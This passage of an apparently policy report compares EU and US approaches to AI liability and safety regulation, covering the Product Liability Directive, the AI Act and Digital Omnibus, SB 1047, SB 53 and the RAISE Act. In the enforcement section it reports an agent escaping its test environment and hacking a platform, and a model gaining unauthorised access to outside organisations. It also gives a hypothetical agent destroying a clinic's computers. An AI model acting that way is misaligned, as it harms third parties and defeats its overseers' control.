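The Commission defended its decision. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, quotes Commissioner Jozef Síkela as saying that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council" to take the directive forward. Síkela also said that the AI Act and the new product law covered certain aspects of liability. Benifei objected that a fine under the AI Act punishes a company without compensating its victims.

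### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

The new Product Liability Directive establishes that software, including AI systems, is a product under European law. The question remains open in American courts. A company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

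A manufacturer remains responsible after the sale for as long as it controls the product. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manufacturer that fails to provide security updates. This rule matters for AI developers that keep updating models on their own servers.

A victim can also sue the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer, and in some circumstances a distributor or another service provider. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries the agent causes, even if another company built it. But the directive gives no claim against a business or public body that merely uses a defective system. The civil society groups considered this a serious gap, because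 a bank or an insurer is often the only company the victim has dealt with.

Under the product law, the diabetic patient whose AI-controlled insulin pump gave her an overdose can sue the pump's manufacturer, and probably the software developer too, without showing that either did anything wrong. She has to show that the pump was not as safe as a patient could expect.

If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form she can understand. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* points out that this may mean compiling or sorting material instead of handing over documents as they are, which could greatly help a patient facing thousands of pages of test logs. Unlike Article 3 of the withdrawn directive,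 the disclosure rule is not limited to high-risk AI systems.

The court will presume that the pump was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the pump failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Delivering several times the right dose would probably count as an obvious malfunction.

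The court will also presume causation if the pump was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. Severe insulin overdoses are known to cause brain damage, so the presumption would help her prove that the overdose injured her. The AI Liability Directive would have required her to prove that link. The manufacturer could still rebut the presumption, for instance with scans showing that the damage came from an earlier stroke.

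Another presumption covers cases in which the technology is too complex for the victim to prove her claim even after disclosure. She must show that she faces "excessive difficulties" and that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The court may then presume the defect, the link or both. This could matter most for AI systems whose behaviour even their developers can't fully explain, but judges will have to decide how much difficulty is excessive.

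### What it leaves out

The directive entitles people to compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. It removes the previous €500 threshold for property damage. It does not cover purely financial losses, discrimination or violations of personality rights, such as harm to a person's reputation. ActuIA contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's terms, which make customers bear losses from an AI agent. If such an agent loses a customer's savings, the directive gives the customer no claim, because the loss is purely financial.

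Property used only for business is also excluded. Even if the AI agent that destroyed the dental clinic's forty computers was defective, the clinic could not recover their cost under the directive and would have to rely on national tort law.

The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. A volunteer who posts a model online is therefore not liable, but a company that builds the model into a product it sells can be liable for the model's defects. It is less clear how the exemption applies to a company that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services.

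A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. This defence could help AI developers, who often learn what their models can do only after release. But it depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether the company knew about it, so a developer that skipped an available safety test could not use the defence for a defect the test would have found.

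The directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, which did not say whether software was a product. The directive probably doesn't cover an agent that escapes during internal testing either, the gap van Sparrentak wanted to close.

### Twenty-seven national laws by 9 December 2026

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In August 2026, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, with Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia the furthest along. Seven more, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps without publishing a draft, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

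Several countries planned to adopt their laws in the autumn, so more than three will probably have done so by the deadline, but some will miss it. Austria's consultation on a draft law ended on 12 November. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

Delay matters to victims because a directive binds governments and does not by itself let one private party sue another. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person must normally rely on existing national law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

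The drafts also differ, even though the directive generally forbids countries from adopting stricter or looser rules. Finland's draft does not allow the defence based on undiscoverable defects, while Germany's keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. Finland and Sweden word the "excessive difficulties" test less strictly, which could make it easier for victims to use. Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this, and courts may have to decide. These differences support Virkkunen's complaint about directives, but the Commission chose directives for both of its liability proposals.

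### Why one law passed

The product liability proposal amended a law that every member state already had. Manufacturers had been liable for defective products without proof of fault since the 1980s. Rejecting the update would have kept that liability but left courts to decide whether rules written for machines and household goods applied to software. Rejecting the AI Liability Directive, by contrast, left in place national fault-based rules that many politicians considered good enough.

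The EU's role was also better established in product liability than in general tort law. Both proposals relied on its power to make laws for the single market, but it had already used that power to harmonise product liability almost forty years earlier. General tort law still belongs mostly to the member states. Frattone describes the EU's own tort law as piecemeal and notes that governments have long struggled to agree on more. The AI Liability Directive would have changed how judges in 27 countries handled proof in ordinary negligence claims, though it left the definition of negligence to national law.

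The product law also covered a narrower range of harms. Courts and insurers are familiar with injuries and property damage, and the claims fall on companies in the supply chain. The AI Liability Directive would have covered any harm that national law compensated, and applied to businesses that used AI as well as those that built it. This broader scope made it more useful to the people the product law left out, but also gave banks, insurers and employers a reason to worry.

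The product law also had better timing than the AI Liability Directive. It did not depend on the AI Act, so the Parliament could vote on it before the European elections of June 2024. Work on the directive resumed only after those elections, when the Parliament had more members opposed to new regulation. By then, governments could argue against the directive by saying that the product law had already made software companies liable.

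## Rules before harm take effect and are partly postponed, 2024 to 2026

The Commission had designed its liability directive to depend on the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act's duties start in stages. By December 2026, its bans on certain uses of AI applied. Its rules for general-purpose models also applied, and the Commission could fine developers that broke them. Most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems did not yet apply. The EU had postponed them by 12 to 16 months in July 2026, less than a week before the first were due to start.

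### Duties on developers of general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The Act's *Article 53* requires the provider to document how it trained and tested the model and to explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it. The provider must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A developer that releases its model under an open-source licence is exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

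Systemic risk is the danger of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Article 55* requires developers of these models to test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to assess and reduce the risks they find. Developers must also report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware against attack. They do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

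These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. For models already on sale by that date, enforcement starts only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that deliberately or negligently breaks the rules. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, even if its model had caused no harm.

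A fine deters only if the Commission is likely to discover the breach. If compliance cost that developer €50 million a year and the Commission had a 5% chance of catching a breach, the expected fine would be at most €30 million, so the developer would save money by ignoring the rule. Liability similarly deters less when victims seldom win. But the Commission can also order a model off the European market, which could cost a large developer more than any fine.

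### The code of practice

The Act states the duties of model providers in general terms. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code to make these duties more specific, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the chapter on safety and security is for developers of models with systemic risk.

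Under the safety chapter, each signatory adopts a framework that sets out how it will assess risks and how much it will accept. Every assessment must consider whether the model could help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate others on a large scale, and whether humans could lose control of it. Before releasing the model, the developer sends the Commission a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. Signatories also agree to deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Each developer defines acceptable risk for itself, so one company's model could be considerably more dangerous than another's even if both companies follow the code.

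Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must show compliance another way. Following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, but the Commission considers a company's commitments under it when setting a fine. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

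Euronews reported in August 2025 that about 26 companies had initially signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. By April 2026 the Commission listed 28, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, and the list included none of the leading Chinese developers. The AI Act's duties still apply to these companies if they offer their models in Europe.

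### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model developers, gained the power to enforce the rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it can investigate. It can demand a model's source code and weights (the numbers that training produces), and as much access as the developer gives its own employees. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market based on initial evidence of a breach. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days to reply.

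These are strong powers for a small staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating models had 36 people.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative before August, but it now expected companies to have their documents ready.

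By then the office also had two incidents from that summer to examine. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. It had not previously raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating both companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the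 AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The steps reported so far are early ones in a process that can end in a fine.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exempts testing from the Act. Yet Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, as well as from its sale or use. The Commission can rely on this wording most easily if the developer was testing a model it already sold. If the model had never been on the market, the developer can argue that it had no duties for it yet. The new Product Liability Directive probably has the same gap.

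### High-risk systems and the Digital Omnibus

The Act's longest list of duties concerns high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as recruitment, education, biometric identification or running critical infrastructure. Others are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use training data of adequate quality, keep technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. Before selling the system, the provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements, a step called a conformity assessment. An outside body takes part in this assessment for many regulated products, but among the sensitive uses, only biometric systems may need one. Most developers of recruitment software, for example, will assess their own systems.

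National authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The AI Office generally supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and the courts. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a compliance guide, lists maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches, and €35 million or 7% for prohibited uses of AI.

The duties on sensitive uses of AI were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those on AI in regulated products a year later. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Commission, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). The duties would have started once the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other guidance were ready, or at the latest by 2 December 2027 for sensitive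 uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The Parliament and the Council turned those final deadlines into fixed starting dates. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the text on 16 June, and the Council announced its approval on 29 June, as Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. The European Union's resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July.

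| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Existing bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine model developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
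| Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The regulation gives cost as a reason for the delay. Technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were late, so keeping the original date would, according to the regulation, have risked "a significant increase in implementation costs". By March 2026, only eight member states had reportedly told the Commission which office would be their contact point, a step due in August 2025. But governments and standards bodies caused these delays, so the delays are poor evidence that the duties were too strict.

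The duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule, probably because they were easier to put into practice. They apply to few companies, a single office enforces them, and the code of practice was ready before they began. The high-risk duties affect employers, banks, hospitals and manufacturers across Europe, and need working authorities in 27 countries, so they had more opponents and more practical problems.

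The postponement will also exempt some systems for longer than the new dates suggest. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market when its requirements take effect only if the provider later changes the design significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that once a company has lawfully sold one unit before then, it can keep selling others of the same design without meeting the requirements. A company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that version to private employers indefinitely. But providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

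Other amendments were permanent. The EU narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI in a product counts as high-risk, and moved machinery largely out of the Act and into the machinery safety law. It also softened the duty on companies to train their staff about AI. But it strengthened enforcement by letting the AI Office inspect the premises of companies whose AI systems it supervises and impose daily penalties on those that refuse to cooperate.

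The Omnibus shows that rules set before harm occurs also meet resistance once companies have to pay to comply. But it did less damage than the withdrawal of the liability directive, because the postponed duties remain law and have a start date.

### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea imposed duties on AI companies without creating new liability rules. Its AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when generative AI is in use and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and hiring. Developers of the largest models must also assess and reduce safety risks. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A person injured by an AI system still has to sue under Korea's general tort and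 product liability law.

The original text of Brazil's AI bill, Bill 2338 of 2023, would have imposed strict liability for harm from high-risk systems and presumed fault for the rest. The version that the Senate passed in December 2024 kept duties to assess and manage risks before harm occurs. It also kept a chapter on liability, but that chapter mostly referred judges to the existing consumer and civil codes, while making it easier for victims to prove their claims. The Senate thus weakened the new liability rules more than it weakened the idea of regulating AI beforehand. The Chamber of Deputies had not voted on the bill by the end of 2025.

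### What victims can claim under the AI Act

The AI Act does not entitle anyone to compensation. *Section 4*, a guide to the Act by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists three remedies: a right to complain to an authority, a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and protection for people who report breaches. Anyone can complain, even if an AI system has not harmed them. Under *Article 85*, the authority must take the complaint into account when it supervises companies, but it cannot order a company to pay the complainant damages.

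Legislators chose this approach. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to compensation when a company violates it and harms them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* describes the rights in the AI Act as limited by comparison. The Act's *Recital 170* asserts that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights an AI system affects. When legislators adopted that sentence in 2024, the Commission's proposed directive to make their claims easier to prove was still pending.

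The delay to the high-risk duties can also weaken claims under other laws. Suppose a manufacturer starts selling the AI-controlled insulin pump in January 2027, and it injures the diabetic patient a month later. The AI Act's requirements on training data will not apply to such pumps until August 2028, so she could not use a breach of them to have the pump presumed defective under the new Product Liability Directive. A patient whom the same model injures in 2030 could not do so either if the manufacturer has not significantly changed the design. Both patients could still rely on the rules for medical devices, or argue that the pump obviously malfunctioned.

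## American states drop liability and keep disclosure, 2023 to 2026

California's SB 1047 combined safety rules and liability rules, which the European Commission had put into separate proposals. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions and let the state sue them for damages if they did not. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by the same senator that makes developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require them to take reasonable care. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. California also strengthened liability in 2025, but only in two narrower laws.

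### What SB 1047 would have done

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, outlined the idea in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk at a tenth as many operations. SB 1047 also covered companies that spent more than $10 million further training someone else's large model.

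Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

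The bill limited critical harm to catastrophes. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill did not hold developers responsible for harm that resulted from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It would not have helped the dental clinic whose forty computers an AI agent destroyed. The clinic would have relied on existing tort law, which the bill left in place.

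Only California's Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaking these safety duties. If a breach caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer would have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later breach. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million and then $60 million. The Attorney General could also have claimed damages, including punitive damages, but the bill didn't say how the money would reach the people harmed.

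The bill would also have made it harder for a developer to avoid paying. It voided contract terms that shifted this liability to customers, and it let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably structured themselves to limit what the state could recover. A developer could not have made itself judgment-proof by placing its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets.

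SB 1047 therefore mixed regulation with liability, but it gave victims no right to sue. It might still have helped them in ordinary negligence cases, because courts can treat the breach of a safety statute as proof of carelessness. It also listed factors in judging reasonable care, including the quality of a developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies.

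### Amendments that moved the bill towards liability

Earlier versions relied more on supervision before any harm occurred. Developers would have had to certify their compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new agency, the Frontier Model Division. The state could have sought large penalties for a breach even if nobody was harmed.

In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it did not support this version. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state might enforce the wrong ones. Anthropic's own leaders had spent months on its safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The company suggested that each developer write and publish its own protocol. Before any harm occurred, the state would penalise developers only for failing to publish or follow their protocols, for false statements about them,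 and for imminent catastrophic risks. If a substandard protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

Anthropic defended shared liability on the grounds that a developer can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack. A laptop manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent a terrorist from using its product to plan one, so courts rightly don't blame it. Anthropic thought AI developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. Such a duty would have weakened a developer's defence that a criminal caused the damage.

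Wiener accepted much of this. Calvin lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments limited penalties on developers to breaches that caused harm or an imminent threat, removed the perjury provision, and abolished the Frontier Model Division, passing its main tasks to an existing agency. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law.

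Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* calls the limit on when the state could sue the most significant amendment to SB 1047 and argues that it greatly reduced the bill's power to protect the public. The limit was narrower than that suggests, since the Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred. Even so, the amendments made the bill more like a liability law and less like regulation. A company the bill would have covered had asked for them, so AI developers have not always preferred rules to liability.

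On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It listed the clearer standard of care as one benefit, because it would give companies a reason to write protocols that prevented catastrophes. It remained concerned about the audits and about injunctions before any harm had occurred.

### The opposition and the veto

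OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener dated the same day, but made no argument about liability. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because catastrophic risks affect national security and differing state laws would slow innovation. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work. Google and Meta also raised concerns, ThePrint reported.

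The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected to SB 1047's liability provisions in a letter written before the August amendments. It argued that existing law limits developers' liability because contracts with users usually rule out negligence claims for purely financial loss. This objection was weak because the bill mainly concerned deaths and physical destruction, and most of the victims would have had no contract with the developer. The firm's argument that the proposed penalties and shutdown orders went beyond tort law was stronger. It also pointed out that several start-ups it had funded had raised well over $100 million for training models, so the threshold would not exempt every young company.

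Four well-known professors supported the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and noted that it did not require a licence.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power instead of their risks. He argued that small specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting. He did not criticise liability. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wanted clear and enforceable "severe consequences for bad actors".

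These reasons do not fully explain why Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year later, because it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the bill he vetoed and also ignores how customers use a model. By then he had an expert report on frontier AI, which the new law cites in support of its approach. SB 53 also required much less of the same companies than the vetoed bill.

### Disclosure without a duty of care

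The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Each developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

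All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the clause on penalties applies only to large developers. The definition of an incident covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, but not one that only destroys property, unless the damage reaches the catastrophic level. A developer whose agent wrecked the dental clinic's computers would probably not have to report it.

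In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that public safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the findings are not binding. The law closely resembles Anthropic's July 2024 proposal without the part about shared liability. It includes the 15-day reporting deadline that Anthropic had requested in place of 72 hours. Anthropic had warned Newsom that transparency alone might let companies declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. SB 53 has this weakness because it penalizes developers for breaking their own promises but sets no minimum for what they must promise.

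According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed even this law, and three other business associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic supported it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the final version also dropped a provision letting the Attorney General update the definitions of covered developers and models.

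New York made a similar change within a single law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version its legislature passed in 2025 banned developers from deploying a model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to BillTrack50, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. That version also borrowed from tort law. PYMNTS reports that a developer would have been liable for harm another person inflicted only if the developer's own activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and a different design or better security could have prevented the harm.

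Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amending act on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The act repealed the original text and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that it cut the maximum penalties by 90% and adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold.

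The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* lists what the Attorney General can sue over: missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the published framework. The list no longer includes releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

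| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (as amended 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to take reasonable care | Yes | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty on developers | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
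| Who can sue over safety duties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Damages for harm | Yes, in a suit by the state | No | No |

None of the three gives victims a private right of action, although SB 53 lets employees sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting dangers. SB 1047 never had a private right of action either, so that cannot be what made it unacceptable. The duty of care disappeared, along with damages and penalties large enough to matter to a frontier developer.

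The remaining penalties are small. In the earlier example, a precaution costs a developer $4 million a year. If the developer had promised it in its framework and faced only one $1 million penalty a year for skipping it, breaking the promise would save $3 million a year, even if the state always caught it. The maximum fines under the EU's AI Act can be hundreds of times larger for a big developer. The American laws give developers other reasons to comply, such as bad publicity and the risk that a plaintiff will use a broken promise as evidence in a negligence case. SB 53 expressly preserves victims' rights under existing law.

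### Two liability laws that California passed

In October 2025, weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed two bills that make it easier to hold AI companies liable. Both took effect on 1 January 2026.

Under AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. If the dental clinic sued in California, the developer could not defend itself by saying that nobody had told the agent to break in. But it could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, that the damage was unforeseeable or that another company was partly to blame, and the clinic would still have to prove negligence. The law may change few verdicts, since courts probably wouldn't have accepted the autonomy defence anyway. Its main effect is probably to stop defendants from using that defence to prolong cases.

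SB 243 includes the private right of action that SB 53 lacks. It applies to companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for responding to users who talk about suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and recover their lawyers' fees, which makes it easier to find a lawyer for a small claim.

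These laws show that California's legislature and governor were willing to expand liability. Several features made the two bills easier to pass than SB 1047. By 2025, parents were suing chatbot companies over the deaths of their teenage children, so legislators could point to actual victims. The victims had been hypothetical in the debate over SB 1047, and in Europe when the Commission proposed its liability directive. SB 243 specified the steps companies had to take, whereas a developer covered by SB 1047 could not have known in advance what a court would consider reasonable care. AB 316 required no new precautions at all. Neither law raised the national security questions that OpenAI had used to argue for federal control.

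Sympathetic victims were not enough to get a bill signed. The same month, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have banned offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably cause certain kinds of harm. He feared the bill might amount to a complete ban on minors using them. For companion chatbots, he accepted a new right to sue but rejected the stricter preventive rule, the reverse of what happened with frontier models. A bill's cost and breadth seem to have mattered more to him than whether it used regulation or liability.

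### Less liability in return for safety plans

Other bills would have reduced developers' liability. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private organisations certify that developers met safety standards. In an early version, developers could have used this certification as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

This scheme would give companies a reason to accept outside scrutiny without requiring the state to design every test. But companies might choose the most lenient certifier, and victims would then lose cases they could have won. SB 813 would have weakened the usual principle that a developer can meet every safety standard and still be negligent, but it stalled in the state Senate's Appropriations Committee in 2025.

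An Illinois bill would have given developers more protection while requiring less of them. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, as PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports. It would have shielded frontier developers from liability if their models contributed to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or to property damage of about $1 billion or more. A developer would have qualified if it had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

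OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a *Wired* report that its support seemed to be a change in strategy, since the company had previously focused on opposing bills that would increase liability.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic opposed the Illinois bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The legal scholar Anat Lior told Munis that the bill set a very low bar for developers, because it would be very hard to prove that a company had acted intentionally. Weil, who favours strict liability for frontier AI, called the approach "pretty indefensible". The bill included no way to enforce the safety plans.

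Under SB 3444's shield, a careless developer whose model seriously injured 99 people could have owed damages to all of them, but if the model had seriously injured 100, the developer would have owed nothing unless its conduct was at least reckless. The bill would also have removed a large developer's incentive to prevent harm it could afford to pay for, such as $2 billion of property damage.

Anthropic preferred another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Judging by these two bills, the largest developers disagreed about liability as much as legislators did.

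### Illinois requires audits and Massachusetts considers more

Illinois legislators sent SB 315 to Governor JB Pritzker in June 2026, and he signed it on 6 July. According to MeriTalk, the bill had passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. Like the California and New York laws, it requires large developers to disclose their safety practices and report incidents. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes further by making developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

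SB 1047 had also required annual audits, so this part of the vetoed bill is now law in another state. Some duties begin on 1 January 2027, and the duties on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm considers the three states' laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models across the country. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026). The laws' similarity partly answers OpenAI's complaint about conflicting state laws, which companies were using in Congress to argue for federal preemption.

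Bills to increase developers' liability have not spread in the same way. Munis reports that Weil has worked on such bills with legislators in New York and Rhode Island. The Rhode Island bill, introduced in 2025, would have imposed strict liability for some injuries that a model caused to non-users, such as the dental clinic. It did not pass that year.

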